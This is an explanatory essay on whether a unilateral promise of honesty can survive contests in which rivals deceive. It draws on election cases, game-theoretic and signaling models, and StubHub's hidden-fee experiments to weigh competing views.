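# Unilateral honesty commitments in contests where rivals deceive freely

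## What an honesty commitment is and how competition tests it

An honesty commitment is a promise by a party to a contest not to deceive the people it is trying to persuade. A contest here means a competition in which rivals try to persuade the same audience and one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Candidates compete for voters, sellers for customers and AI developers for users. The promise is hardest to keep when only one side makes it. A candidate who promises not to use doctored videos may still face an opponent who uses them, and voters who watch both may not know which candidate is being honest. Economists can work out in theory what determines whether such a promise lasts, but they need evidence about real audiences to measure those factors.

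### Lying, deceiving and advocating

What the promise rules out depends on what counts as deceiving, and lying is only part of that. Under the traditional philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she tells someone else something she believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. Proving a lie therefore requires proving what the speaker believed and intended.

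After the 2010 general election, an English election court voided the result in Oldham East and Saddleworth, where the Labour candidate, Phil Woolas, had won by 103 votes. According to Rochdale Online's *Election campaign re-run ordered*, his campaign literature had suggested that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, courted Muslim extremists who advocated violence against Woolas, and refused to condemn their threats. The court found that both statements were untrue and that Woolas had not believed them. He strongly disputed the finding of dishonesty. He took a point of law to the High Court, but Thomas, Tugendhat and Davies (2010) let the outcome stand, and he was barred from the House of Commons for three years. The statute covers only false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and the High Court set aside a third statement because it did not fit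 that description. A lie about a rival's tax policy would presumably fall outside the law.

People can also deceive without stating anything false. A civilian who wears a police uniform makes no statement, but people who see the uniform will think the wearer is a police officer. Similarly, during a televised debate in the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservative Party's press office renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK". According to the BBC's *Election debate*, Twitter said the party had misled the public. The party's chairman, James Cleverly, replied that the account's nature was clear because its handle was still CCHQPress. A reader who missed the handle and took the posts for an independent fact-checker's work would have formed a false belief even if every post had been accurate.

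People can mislead by choosing which truths to present. Dale's *Fact check* for CNN reviewed a social media account run by Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. One post was a five-second clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, speaking to a firefighters' union. In it, Vance said that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union and that "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stopped just before he added "but not me, and not Donald Trump". The Harris campaign defended the post by saying, correctly, that it was a direct quotation.

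The same can be done with numbers. In the 2024 British election campaign, the Conservatives claimed that a Labour government would mean £2,000 of tax rises per working household. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR highlights the importance of transparency in election claims* pointed out that a listener who had not read the party's full costing document could not know that the figure was a sum over four years. Spread evenly, it comes to £500 a year. The regulator took no position on whether the £2,000 figure was right.

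A party that promises not to deceive can still be a sharp advocate. It can argue one side, choose the issues that favor it and attack its rival. At the end of a presidential debate a week before the election, Reagan asked American voters, "Are you better off than you were four years ago?" (Reagan, 1980). He chose the question because it hurt the sitting president, and he mentioned nothing that might have excused the president's record. But voters could answer the question from their own lives, and it gave them no false belief.

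Every advocate selects what to present, so most disputes are likely to be about when selection becomes misleading. A rough test is whether the omitted material would overturn the impression left by the rest, as Vance's next seven words did, or would only add points that the other side can make itself.

### Sobel's formal distinction

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel formally distinguishes lying from deception. In his model, a sender who knows the true state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who does not know the state and must make a decision. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the true state is one of these possibilities". Such a message is true if the true state is among the possibilities named and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if it names only the true state. These definitions do not depend on how the receiver interprets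 the message.

Deception does depend on that. In Sobel's model a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent a different one that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. In symbols, write μ(· | m) for the receiver's beliefs after hearing message m. Then m is deceptive if there is another available message n, one that leaves the truth at least some probability, such that

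μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ stands for beliefs that give the truth no chance at all. The beliefs after m are, in other words, a diluted version of the beliefs after n, and what dilutes them is error.

The Vance clip is an example, though the figures here are invented. Suppose listeners who hear the full sentence are 90% sure that Vance was exempting himself from the charge, which he was, and listeners who hear only the clip are 30% sure. The second belief is a weighted average of the first, with weight one third, and certainty that he was not exempting himself, with weight two thirds (1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 0% = 30%). So p is one third, and the clip is deceptive although it contains no lie.

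Sellers can also lie without deceiving anyone, as when every seller in a market exaggerates and every buyer knows by how much. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* repeats an old excuse from an executive who wondered whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it. On Sobel's definitions it is still a lie, though it may not deceive anyone. An honest seller in such a market still suffers, because buyers who have learned to treat every claim as exaggerated will treat accurate claims the same way, unless they can tell which sellers are honest.

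Sobel's definition of deception is too broad for a campaign promise. It covers any message that withholds something useful, so Reagan's question would probably count, because he could have added facts that brought voters closer to the truth. Hardly any campaigner could promise to avoid that. Here, deception means only causing or trying to cause a false belief, whether by a false statement, a fabricated image, a misleading selection of truths or a disguise like factcheckUK. Because the definition includes attempts, a party that publishes a fake has broken its promise even if nobody falls for it.

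### Three kinds of commitment

A unilateral commitment is a promise of restraint that holds whatever rivals do. For example, a candidate makes one when she promises not to publish fabricated footage of her opponent and intends to keep that promise even if the opponent publishes such footage of her. A conditional commitment holds only while rivals keep to it too. Rivals make a collective commitment together, for instance by signing a code of conduct, a written set of campaign rules.

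A conditional commitment gives the rival a reason to hold back, since deceiving would release the other side. But the party that made it has to judge what the rival has done, and may be wrong. If an anonymous supporter circulates a fake video, the candidate has to decide whether her opponent was behind it before she knows whether her own promise still binds her. A unilateral commitment avoids this problem, but it gives the rival no such reason to hold back. Its advantage is that voters who trust the promise know what to expect from the candidate without having to follow what her opponent does. A collective commitment requires the rivals to agree on the rules and someone to decide who has broken them.

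American campaigns in 2026 had no common rule on AI in political ads, and their practices were uneven. By 4 September the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a tally by academics who track political advertising, had identified at least 164 political ads that sponsors had generated or enhanced with AI. Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups accounted for 80% of them and pro-Democratic sponsors for 11%, and 69% carried no disclaimer about AI. Federal law did not require one. But an AI-made ad may deceive nobody, the tally misses ads whose use of AI is hard to spot, and a party that runs fewer of them has not necessarily promised anything. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) mentions, among other cases, an AI-generated video that a Democratic House candidate in New York released against the Republican Elise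 Stefanik. Still, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that some campaigns label their AI material although nothing obliges them to, which is a small form of unilateral restraint when their opponents do not.

### What it means for a commitment to survive

People who ask whether honesty can survive competition may be asking whether a party that promises to be honest keeps its promise, whether it stays competitive while doing so, or whether the practice spreads to its rivals.

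An honesty promise can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A candidate who tells the truth through three elections and loses them all has kept her promise but has not stayed competitive. A company can hold its place in the market by quietly dropping what it promised. A losing candidate may even change what voters expect, so that later candidates adopt a practice that did not help her. Keeping a promise and staying competitive are somewhat connected, because a party that always loses will eventually run out of money or replace its leaders, and the new leaders may not feel bound by the promise. But a party can continue for a long time at a modest disadvantage, so the size of the disadvantage matters.

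### A contest with two rivals

To illustrate that size with made-up figures, suppose two candidates compete for one audience. If both are honest, each has a 50% chance of winning. The same is true if both deceive, because their advantages cancel. If only one deceives, that candidate has a 54% chance of winning and the honest one has 46%. We would need evidence to know whether the real figures are close to these.

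| | Rival is honest | Rival deceives |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is honest** | 50% | 46% |
| **Candidate deceives** | 54% | 50% |

*The candidate's chance of winning. The rival has the remainder.*

The gain from deceiving, written g, is how much a party raises its chance of winning the current contest by deceiving. Here g is 4 percentage points whether the rival is honest (from 50% to 54%) or deceptive (from 46% to 50%). The table doesn't show the effect on the audience, which is worse informed whenever either candidate deceives, including when both do and their chances are even again.

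To predict what the candidates will do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, and driving on the right is one in France, because a driver who switched sides alone would be worse off. An equilibrium need not be the best arrangement for anybody. In one isolated contest with the figures above, each candidate does better by deceiving, whatever the other does, which is why a unilateral promise of honesty at first looks like a serious disadvantage.

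Most contests recur. Political parties fight one election after another, and shops hope to see their customers again. In what game theorists call a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and what one of them did earlier can affect how others treat it later. Repetition adds three more quantities to consider.

The detection rate, q, is the probability that the audience both learns of a deception and attributes it to the right party. The Harris campaign openly ran the account that posted the Vance clip, so anyone who realized the clip was deceptive knew whom to blame. An unsigned leaflet, however, can be exposed as false without consequences for its author.

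The reputational loss, r, is the fall in a party's chance of winning each later contest once it is known to have deceived. If r were 2 percentage points, an exposed candidate would have a 48% chance of winning each later contest against an honest rival, instead of 50%. The law barred Woolas from standing for three years, a far harsher penalty, but his case was exceptional. Thomas and colleagues noted that only seven election petitions had succeeded since 1918 and that the last to unseat an MP had done so in 1924. For nearly every other campaign deception, any penalty has to come from the voters.

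The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to the next contest relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, winning the next contest is worth 0.9 times as much as winning this one, and winning the contest after that is worth 0.81 times as much. A candidate who plans to retire after this election has a δ close to zero. Her party will be running candidates for decades and should have a much higher δ, so the two may disagree about whether a lie is worth the risk. Whether a reputation for honesty is worth protecting depends on how g compares with q, r and δ taken together.

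### Four views and two questions of fact

There are four main views on promising honesty while rivals remain free to deceive. The first is that honesty is self-defeating, because a party that gives up deception hands its rivals an advantage and eventually loses its place to them. The second is that honesty is an advantage, because audiences notice it and reward it by more than deception would have brought in. The third is that parties can sustain honesty only under rules that bind all of them equally. The fourth is that a party owes its audience honesty whether or not it wins.

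Much of the disagreement depends on how much deception gains (g) and whether audiences punish it (which depends on q and r). If g is close to zero, an honest party gives up very little, and the claim that it disarms itself is much weaker. If g is large and voters seldom find out or seldom care, it is hard to argue that honesty pays, and the case for common rules is stronger. Those who think a party must be honest even at a loss can establish that duty without settling either question, but the answers determine how much they are asking the party to give up.

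## The view that an honest party disarms itself

The view that honesty is self-defeating is at least five centuries old. Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine diplomat, wrote *The Prince* around 1513 to advise rulers on gaining and keeping power. In the chapter *Concerning the Way in Which Princes Should Keep Faith*, he admits that everyone praises a prince who keeps his word. But in his experience, the princes who did great things cared little for their promises and beat those who relied on them. He argues that because men are bad and will not keep faith with the prince, "you too are not bound to observe it with them", though he concedes that this advice would be wrong if all men were good.

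Machiavelli still wants the prince to look honest, and even to be honest when he safely can, so long as he is ready to stop. Such a prince might willingly announce an honesty commitment and then abandon it the first time it worked against him.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a more careful version in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. He argues that when no authority can enforce an agreement, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy". He also argues that nobody is obliged to give up a liberty if others will not give up theirs, because doing so would expose him "to prey". A candidate who is the only one to promise honesty is in a similar position, except that her opponent has not even agreed to follow.

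Hobbes objects only to going first without protection. He thinks people should be willing to give up a liberty when others are too, and that a power strong enough to compel both sides makes it unreasonable to fear that the other will break the agreement. Later in Part I of *Leviathan*, he adds that keeping an agreement is not against reason once the other side has performed, partly because nobody can hope to survive without allies. He would therefore not object to a conditional commitment, and people who want common rules can cite him as easily as people who think honesty is hopeless.

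The best-known business version of this view is Albert Carr's 1968 essay "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", which compared business to poker. "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches," he wrote (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). Carr argued that bluffing in business is permissible and that success requires it. A College of Charleston course outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, summarizes the second point as the claim that people who refuse to bluff put themselves at a serious disadvantage.

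Carr's argument that bluffing is permissible is weak when the audience, such as voters or customers, has not agreed to play. Poker players all sit down knowing that the others will bluff, so a bluff may deceive nobody in Sobel's sense. But even if Carr is wrong that bluffing is permissible, he could still be right that the honest firm loses.

Campaigners have made the same argument about elections. In 2017 progressive Democrats created a Facebook page called "Dry Alabama" to hurt Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the US Senate. The page appeared to be the work of Baptists who supported Moore and wanted the state to ban alcohol. Matt Osborne, an activist who worked on the project, told the New York Times that he hoped such tactics would someday be illegal. Until then, he believed, Republicans would use them, and for Democrats to refuse meant "fighting with one hand tied behind your back".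 He called it a moral imperative to do whatever it takes.

It is far from clear that such tactics worked. Reason (2019) remarked that nobody thought another deceptive operation against Moore had any impact. That operation had a budget of $100,000 in a race that cost $51 million.

### Solving the single contest

In the example of the two evenly matched candidates, deceiving gains a candidate four points whether or not her rival is honest, so she does not need to guess what the rival will do.

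The rival reasons the same way, so both deceive. This is the only equilibrium, because in every other cell of the table at least one candidate could gain by switching. A candidate who has promised honesty and keeps the promise has a 46% chance of winning. A party that ran such candidates in 100 such races would expect to win 46 instead of 50.

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But here only the voters are worse off when both candidates deceive. The candidates would be worse off too if deceiving were expensive. If each campaign spent the equivalent of one point on producing fakes, deceiving would still gain a candidate three points on balance, but if both deceived, both would finish at the equivalent of 49%. Rivals therefore have much more reason to want a common rule when deception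 is expensive.

HuffPost's *The Presidential Politics Game*, a contributor's essay about the 2012 American election, applies this logic to a real race. The leading candidate wants to stay ahead, the trailing one wants to catch up, and misleading claims can win votes for either. The essay adds that neither worries about repelling voters, since both are misleading them. This explains well why two deceivers carry on, but it doesn't show that an honest candidate would lose. If one of them stopped, voters repelled by the other's deception could switch to the honest candidate. The four points in the example have to be what remains after those voters have moved.

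The disadvantage can also build up without anyone deciding to deceive. Suppose that half of all candidates are honest, that they meet in random pairs, and that after each election the losers' successors copy the winners. Honest candidates lose to deceivers slightly more often than they beat them, so the honest share falls to 48% after one election and about 31% after ten. This is probably the best reason to think a small disadvantage matters in the long run, although it assumes that successors copy whatever the winners did and that voters never learn anything about the deceivers.

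### What the argument assumes

Four assumptions take us from the table to the conclusion that a party should not promise honesty alone:

1. Deceiving raises a party's chance of winning.
2. The audience cannot tell who is deceiving it, at least not before it chooses.
3. The present contest is what matters.
4. A party that loses can do no good.

Machiavelli supports the claim that deception benefits the deceiver with the example of Pope Alexander VI, who, he says, did nothing but deceive people and always found victims. But one successful deceiver is weak evidence of how deceivers fare on average, and Machiavelli does not count the princes whom deceit ruined.

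Machiavelli thought audiences could rarely detect deception, writing that "everyone sees what you appear to be, few really know what you are". That may have been true of a Renaissance court. Voters today have fact-checkers and hostile journalists to expose lies, though the corrections may not reach them before election day. Even voters who cannot identify a particular lie may suspect one and discount what they hear, which in some economic models is enough to restrain liars.

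The assumption that only the present contest matters fits a candidate near retirement better than a party or a shop. It also fits Hobbes's argument less well than it first seems, because his remark about needing allies concerns later dealings.

Osborne relies most heavily on the idea that a loser can do no good, because that idea makes a forecast about winning a reason to deceive. But losing parties do have some influence, since they can oppose, criticize and run again. Also, if a Democrat may deceive because so much depends on the result, so may a Republican who thinks the same. If both deceive, their chances return to 50%, and neither cause has gained anything over a race in which both were honest. Osborne could fairly answer that he controls only one side and so cannot choose an honest race.

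An obvious objection to this view is that if a rival is deceiving people, the honest party can tell them so and win them over. In many markets that would be the natural way to compete.

### Why exposing a rival may earn nothing

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), the economists Gabaix and Laibson explain why this can fail. They study firms that advertise a low price for a main product and hide the prices of extras. Hiding prices can work because some customers don't think about extras at all when they choose. If every customer were alert, hiding them would backfire, because customers would assume that hidden prices are high.

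In their example, a hotel called Hilton pays $100 to supply a room. Guests who haven't thought about extras spend $20 on things like parking and phone calls, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes Hilton's total takings down to its costs, so it advertises rooms at $80 and makes up the difference on the extras.

Suppose an honest hotel, Transparent, charges $100 for a room and nothing for extras, while Hilton charges $80 for a room but also charges for extras. Guests who look only at the room price choose Hilton. Transparent then runs advertisements warning guests about Hilton's extras, and every guest reads and believes them. A guest can now avoid the extras, for example by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. Staying at Hilton costs her the equivalent of $90, which is still less than Transparent's $100, so she chooses Hilton.

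The campaign has helped Hilton's guests and hurt Hilton, which now gets $80 for a room that costs it $100. Transparent has gained no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, where "debiasing" means teaching customers to see the trick. Neither hotel has any reason to teach them, even if advertising is free.

The result depends on how many guests are unaware. If some guests already avoid the extras, Hilton earns less from those guests and has to charge more for the room. The figures below use the same costs.

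| Share of guests unaware of extras | Hilton's room price | Cost to an aware guest at Hilton | Cost to an unaware guest at Hilton | Cost at Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $90 | $100 | $100 |
| 75% | $85 | $95 | $105 | $100 |
| 50% | $90 | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| 25% | $95 | $105 | $115 | $100 |

*Hilton charges just enough to break even. An aware guest's cost includes $10 of inconvenience. In the top row, the aware guest is one whom Transparent has just warned.*

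With 75% unaware, aware guests still do better at Hilton, because unaware guests subsidize their rooms. At 50%, the subsidy just covers the inconvenience of avoiding the extras. Below 50%, aware guests prefer Transparent, so honest pricing can win. In general, hiding can persist when the unaware share is greater than e/p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the extras and p̄ is the most a firm can charge for them. In this example, e/p̄ is 10/20, or one half.

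Gabaix and Laibson agree that many guests learn about hidden charges. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges to hide.

The mechanism is simpler if guests can't avoid the charge. A room at $80 with a compulsory $20 fee costs the same as a room at $100. Guests who know about the fee have no reason to prefer the honest hotel, and those who don't know prefer the $80 room because it looks cheaper. Gabaix and Laibson find that when some customers are unaware of such a fee, hiding it is the only equilibrium.

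### StubHub shows its full prices

In January 2014 StubHub, an American website for reselling event tickets, tried being the honest seller by showing the full price, fees included, from the first page. Laura Dooley, the company's head of government relations, later said in *StubHub Remarks for the White House Convening* (2023) that the company expected customers to like the change and rivals to have to copy it. Rivals didn't copy it, and buyers assumed that StubHub's prices excluded fees, as everyone else's did, and concluded that its tickets were more expensive. StubHub lost a significant share of the market and in the fall of 2015 went back to adding fees at the end of the purchase.

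Dooley was asking for a federal rule when she said this, so the story suited her purpose. Pollstar reported brokers' complaints that sales on StubHub had fallen by 15% to 50%, but also that Ticketmaster was competing harder and using paperless tickets to keep seats off the site. We therefore can't tell from the loss of market share alone how much honest pricing hurt StubHub.

An experiment that StubHub ran just before the reversal is much better evidence. Blake, Moshary and colleagues analyzed it in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020). Between 19 and 31 August 2015, the site randomly split several million American visitors in half. One half still saw full prices from the start, with prominent notices that all fees were included. The other half saw prices without fees until checkout, where StubHub added about 15% plus any delivery charge. Both groups saw the same tickets from the same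 sellers.

Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more over the experiment. They were about 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent about 5% more per purchase, mostly because they chose better seats. Showing full prices therefore brought in about 17% less revenue than hiding the fees, even though StubHub told those visitors that its prices were complete.

Visitors who saw the lower prices were almost 19% more likely to select a ticket. When the fees appeared at checkout, they were almost 45% less likely than the other group to complete the purchase. But so many more of them had reached checkout that StubHub still benefited.

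Experience with the site protected visitors only a little, as hiding the fees still raised revenue by 15% among those who had visited at least ten times before. Blake and colleagues could not randomly assign experience, so frequent visitors may differ from others in other ways, such as income. An earlier StubHub experiment, in 2012, had a similar result. The site showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and visitors were roughly 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, though the estimate is imprecise because there were so few matches.

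The 2015 experiment measured the gain from hiding fees while competitors were hiding theirs, which corresponds to moving from 46% to 50% in the two-candidate example. It did not measure what StubHub would have gained by hiding fees from customers who were used to honest prices everywhere. Some of the extra revenue probably came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, so we cannot treat all 21% as business taken from rivals.

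### A rule for every seller

StubHub eventually got much of what it had asked for when the US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) took effect on 12 May that year. Anyone who advertises a price for live-event tickets or short-term lodging must now show the total, including compulsory fees, more prominently than other prices. Sellers can still set whatever fees they like, and can list taxes, delivery and optional extras separately. The commission had first proposed a rule for all industries, then narrowed it to these two.

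The agency justified the rule with the disarmament argument. It wrote that businesses wanting to compete on their true prices "are undercut" by those that hide fees, and that this starts a "race to the bottom". When a rule makes every site show full prices, buyers don't need to wonder whether a $115 ticket is a $100 ticket with the fee included.

Companies can still be tempted to cheat, however. In April 2026 the FTC announced that StubHub would pay $10 million to settle charges that it had left compulsory fees out of displayed prices from 12 to 14 May 2025, the first three days of the fee rule. The National Football League released its schedule on 14 May, which StubHub described in its plan as "a 99th percentile traffic event". The FTC's *StubHub Complaint* alleges that the company knew breaking the rule would give it an advantage, and Front Office Sports (2026) reported the government's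 claim that competing platforms had complied. StubHub neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). If the allegations are true, StubHub, which had earlier lost business by being honest when its rivals were not, tried to win business by hiding fees while they followed the rule.

### How far hidden fees resemble deceptive persuasion

A ticket price that leaves out a compulsory fee misleads in much the same way as the clip of Vance that stopped before the end of his sentence. The number is accurate, but a buyer who takes it for the full price is wrong about what she will pay. StubHub's experiment is therefore good evidence that misleading buyers with selected truths can be profitable, and that an honest seller can lose by refusing to do it.

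The 21% is not a reliable estimate for elections, though. StubHub's buyers learned the full price before they paid, and many then left. A voter who believes a fake video may not learn the truth before voting, which could make deception more effective in politics than in ticket sales. On the other hand, voters may care more about being lied to than concert ticket shoppers care about a fee.

The experiment also provides weak evidence that hiding fees may do little harm to a seller's reputation. Every buyer who reached checkout found out about the fee and could see who was charging it, so the detection rate among buyers was close to 100%. Yet those who bought after seeing the fees late were about 3% less likely to abandon the site afterwards than those who had seen full prices from the start. Blake and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a purchase also teaches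 people that the site is reliable. Customers who think that every ticket site adds fees may also see no point in punishing one.

The hotel example is harder to apply to elections. A guest who learns about Hilton's extras can still stay there and enjoy the cheap room, but a voter who learns that a candidate has lied gets no similar benefit from supporting him. Transparent also gained nothing from Hilton's losses because the guests stayed at Hilton, whereas in a two-candidate race the honest candidate benefits even if her rival's disappointed supporters stay home.

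## The view that honesty wins support

In the example of the two candidates, the deceiver gains four points because enough voters believe him. Voters who expect candidates to lie may trust his promises less and may prefer a rival who says things a liar would usually avoid. Honesty can help a candidate even in a single election where voters know nothing about anyone's record, although people who think honesty wins support often have reputation in mind, which takes several contests to build.

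### Why a popular promise may be worth little

Callander and Wilkie (2007), in *Lies, damned lies, and political campaigns*, modeled an election in which each candidate has a policy that he will carry out if he wins, whatever he promised. Some candidates can misstate that policy without suffering for it, while others suffer more the bigger the lie, for example from a bad conscience.

Candidates who lie converge on the promise that the median voter likes best. The median voter has half the electorate on either side of her, and on a single issue the candidate who wins her vote wins the election. She knows that liars want to please her, so she discounts the promises she hears.

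Suppose that views on public spending run from 0 to 100, that the median voter is at 50, and that liars' real views are spread evenly across that scale. A liar who promises 50 will on average end up 25 points away from what the median voter wants. If 92% of the candidates who promise 50 are liars, she should expect a policy about 23 points off. An honest candidate who promises 60 will be only 10 points off. The median voter therefore does better with the honest candidate at 60, although she prefers the promise of 50.

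Callander and Wilkie find that candidates who are more willing to lie have a limited advantage, and that more honest candidates win a significant share of elections. A picture caption in Chipman's *Political Machinations* (2016), an article for Stanford's business school, contains the question of whether politicians who lie win more often, followed by the answer "Quite the opposite". That answer is wrong as a summary of this model. Callander told Chipman only that lying has a natural limit, because when every candidate echoes public opinion, one can stand out "by being a little more extreme, but being a little more honest".

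Even the more honest candidates in this model may tell a small lie when it wins enough votes, because the lie carries only a small penalty for them. A candidate who has made a sincere unilateral commitment to honesty has ruled out such lies.

### Candidates who never misstate their views

In *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition* (2007), Kartik and McAfee studied candidates who state their real position even if it loses them the election, a trait they call character. Voters cannot see which candidates have character, but they want it in a politician, partly because they cannot watch everything he will do in office. Candidates without character say whatever gives them the best chance of winning, which may happen to be what they believe.

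Suppose that 30% of candidates are honest and that one in five of those truly holds the popular view. The other honest candidates hold an unpopular view and admit it. All the liars claim the popular view. Out of 100 candidates, 76 then make the popular promise, and only six of them are honest. By Bayes's rule, which tells us how to update a probability on new evidence,

P(honest | popular promise) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%.

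Before a candidate speaks, voters think there is a 30% chance that she is honest. The popular promise lowers that to 8%, and an unpopular one raises it to 100%. The popular promise is a signal, meaning an action that reveals something about the person taking it because a different kind of person would find it harder to take. An honest candidate with an unpopular view won't make that promise because she would have to lie, but a liar is willing to make it.

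How much this helps the honest candidate depends on what voters will give up for honesty. Suppose they would accept the unpopular policy in return for a candidate who is 50 percentage points more likely to be honest. The gap is 92 points, so the unpopular promise wins easily, and every liar then wants to make it too. If all 70 did, only 24 of the 94 candidates making the unpopular promise would be honest, and voters would go back to preferring the popular one. The liars' choices are stable only when voters are indifferent between the two promises.

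| Out of 100 candidates | Popular promise | Unpopular promise |
|---|---|---|
| Honest candidates | 6 | 24 |
| Liars, if all claim the popular view | 70 | 0 |
| *Chance that the speaker is honest* | *8%* | *100%* |
| Liars, in equilibrium | 54 | 16 |
| *Chance that the speaker is honest* | *10%* | *60%* |

*Invented figures. In equilibrium the gap in honesty is 50 points, which just makes up for the unpopular policy.*

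Kartik and McAfee prove the same thing for a continuous range of positions. Write b for the share of honest candidates, f(x) for how common position x is among them, and s(x) for how often liars promise x. Write u(x) for how much the median voter likes x as a policy, and λ for the weight she puts on honesty. For every position that liars ever promise, it must be true that

u(x) + λ · b·f(x) / [b·f(x) + (1 − b)·s(x)] = a constant.

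The fraction is the chance that a candidate who promises x is honest. If one position gave the median voter more in total than the others, liars would all move there, and the chance that a candidate promising it was honest would fall until the advantage disappeared. Kartik and McAfee show that the only equilibrium is the one in which no position has such an advantage. In that equilibrium, no liar would want to change his promise even after hearing his rival's.

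In the table's equilibrium, honest candidates and liars each win half their elections, so the gain from deceiving, g, is zero. This holds even though voters in this example cannot detect lies and have no record to go on, which is a serious problem for the view that an honest party disarms itself.

However, some honest candidates hold views that voters won't accept from anyone. Suppose that six of the 24 honest candidates with unpopular views are extremists like this. They lose to everyone except each other and win 3% of the time, while everyone else wins 53%. Honest candidates as a group then win 43% of their elections, ten points less than liars. For an extremist, g is 50 points, and for the other honest candidates it is still zero. Kartik and McAfee show more generally that a liar wins at least as often as an honest candidate. So in this model honesty never improves a candidate's chance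 of winning, and whether it reduces that chance depends on what the candidate believes.

Honest candidates don't necessarily do better when voters care more about honesty, because liars respond to that too. If voters required only a 20-point gap in honesty to accept the unpopular policy, 41 of the 70 liars would promise it, and the chance that such a promise came from an honest candidate would fall from 60% to 37%. As honesty becomes all-important to voters, liars copy the honest candidates' positions exactly, and the promises tell voters nothing about who is honest.

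Kartik and McAfee cite the Flemish Liberal Party in Belgium, which in 1994 committed itself to whatever policy most Belgians preferred in a public poll, and lost badly to a less centrist party. In 1999 it ran on a less centrist platform without such a poll and won. They also cite John McCain, who was seeking the Republican presidential nomination in 1999 when he told an audience in Iowa that he would say things they didn't want to hear, and then attacked the ethanol subsidies that many of them liked. These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the Belgian party had new leaders by 1999 and McCain lost the nomination. Kartik and McAfee also point out that a candidate who takes an unpopular stand may be a liar imitating someone with convictions.

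The same problem arises when candidates know things about policy that voters don't. *Information Revelation and (Anti-)Pandering in Elections* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2012) found that candidates who mainly want to win may exaggerate what they know instead of leaning toward what voters already believe, so a bold position can also be a distortion.

### Models with different politicians

Voters may reward an unwelcome admission even if they don't value honesty for its own sake. *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2014) starts from the idea that politicians in office do things to look good. If voters are unsure of a politician's views, he may make bad decisions to prove that he shares theirs. The paper's example is a president who avoids going to China for fear of seeming soft on communism. Richard Nixon had less to prove because his anti-communism was never in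 doubt.

Suppose a candidate who admits an unpopular bias will get 20% of decisions wrong by the voters' standards, and one who claims to agree with them will get 30% wrong by trying to prove it. Voters should then choose the candidate who admitted the bias, and a politician who cares only about winning has a reason to admit it. But the result requires politicians to care a lot about their reputation compared with policy, and even more about holding office. Kartik and Van Weelden also find that another equilibrium always exists, in which voters learn nothing from what candidates say.

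Other reasonable assumptions are less favorable to candidates who keep their word. In Callander and Wilkie's model, winners ignore their promises and do what they prefer, and losers don't care what the winner does. Asako (2011), in *Campaign Promises as an Imperfect Signal*, objects to both assumptions. In Asako's model, a winner faces a larger penalty the further he departs from his promise, and a loser is affected by the winner's policy. An extremist stands to lose more from his rival's policy than a moderate does, so he is willing to promise more to win. Asako finds that a moderate never has a better chance of winning than an extremist, although the extremist will depart further from his promise.

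This doesn't directly contradict Callander and Wilkie's finding about honest candidates, because Asako's candidates differ in their policy views, not in how much they mind lying. But it makes it risky to forecast real elections from any one of these models.

### When the audience can check

Voters can't verify a candidate's intentions, but they can check many other claims. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) each explained why someone whose claims can be checked may find it hard to hide anything.

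Suppose sellers offer laptops whose batteries last anywhere from one to ten hours, with each whole number equally likely, and buyers can test any figure a seller states. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 5.5 hours, so sellers whose batteries last six hours or more do better by stating the figure. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller's battery lasts at most five hours, and three on average, so sellers with four or five hours state theirs too. The average among those still silent falls to two hours, so the three-hour seller discloses, and then the two-hour seller. Only the one-hour seller has nothing to gain from disclosing, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's battery lasts one hour.

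Vague claims don't help either. If a seller says "at least four hours", an alert buyer will assume exactly four.

An honest seller in this market doesn't need anyone's trust. She is protected because her rivals gain nothing by hiding things. They have to reveal as much as she does, so she gets no special credit for her honesty.

The argument fails if buyers don't wonder why a seller is silent, like the guests in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example who never think about extras. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition can protect less sophisticated audiences if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever one party leaves out an important fact, another has a reason to supply it. For example, when the Conservatives gave their £2,000 figure for Labour's tax rises, Labour had good reason to point out that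 it was a total over four years.

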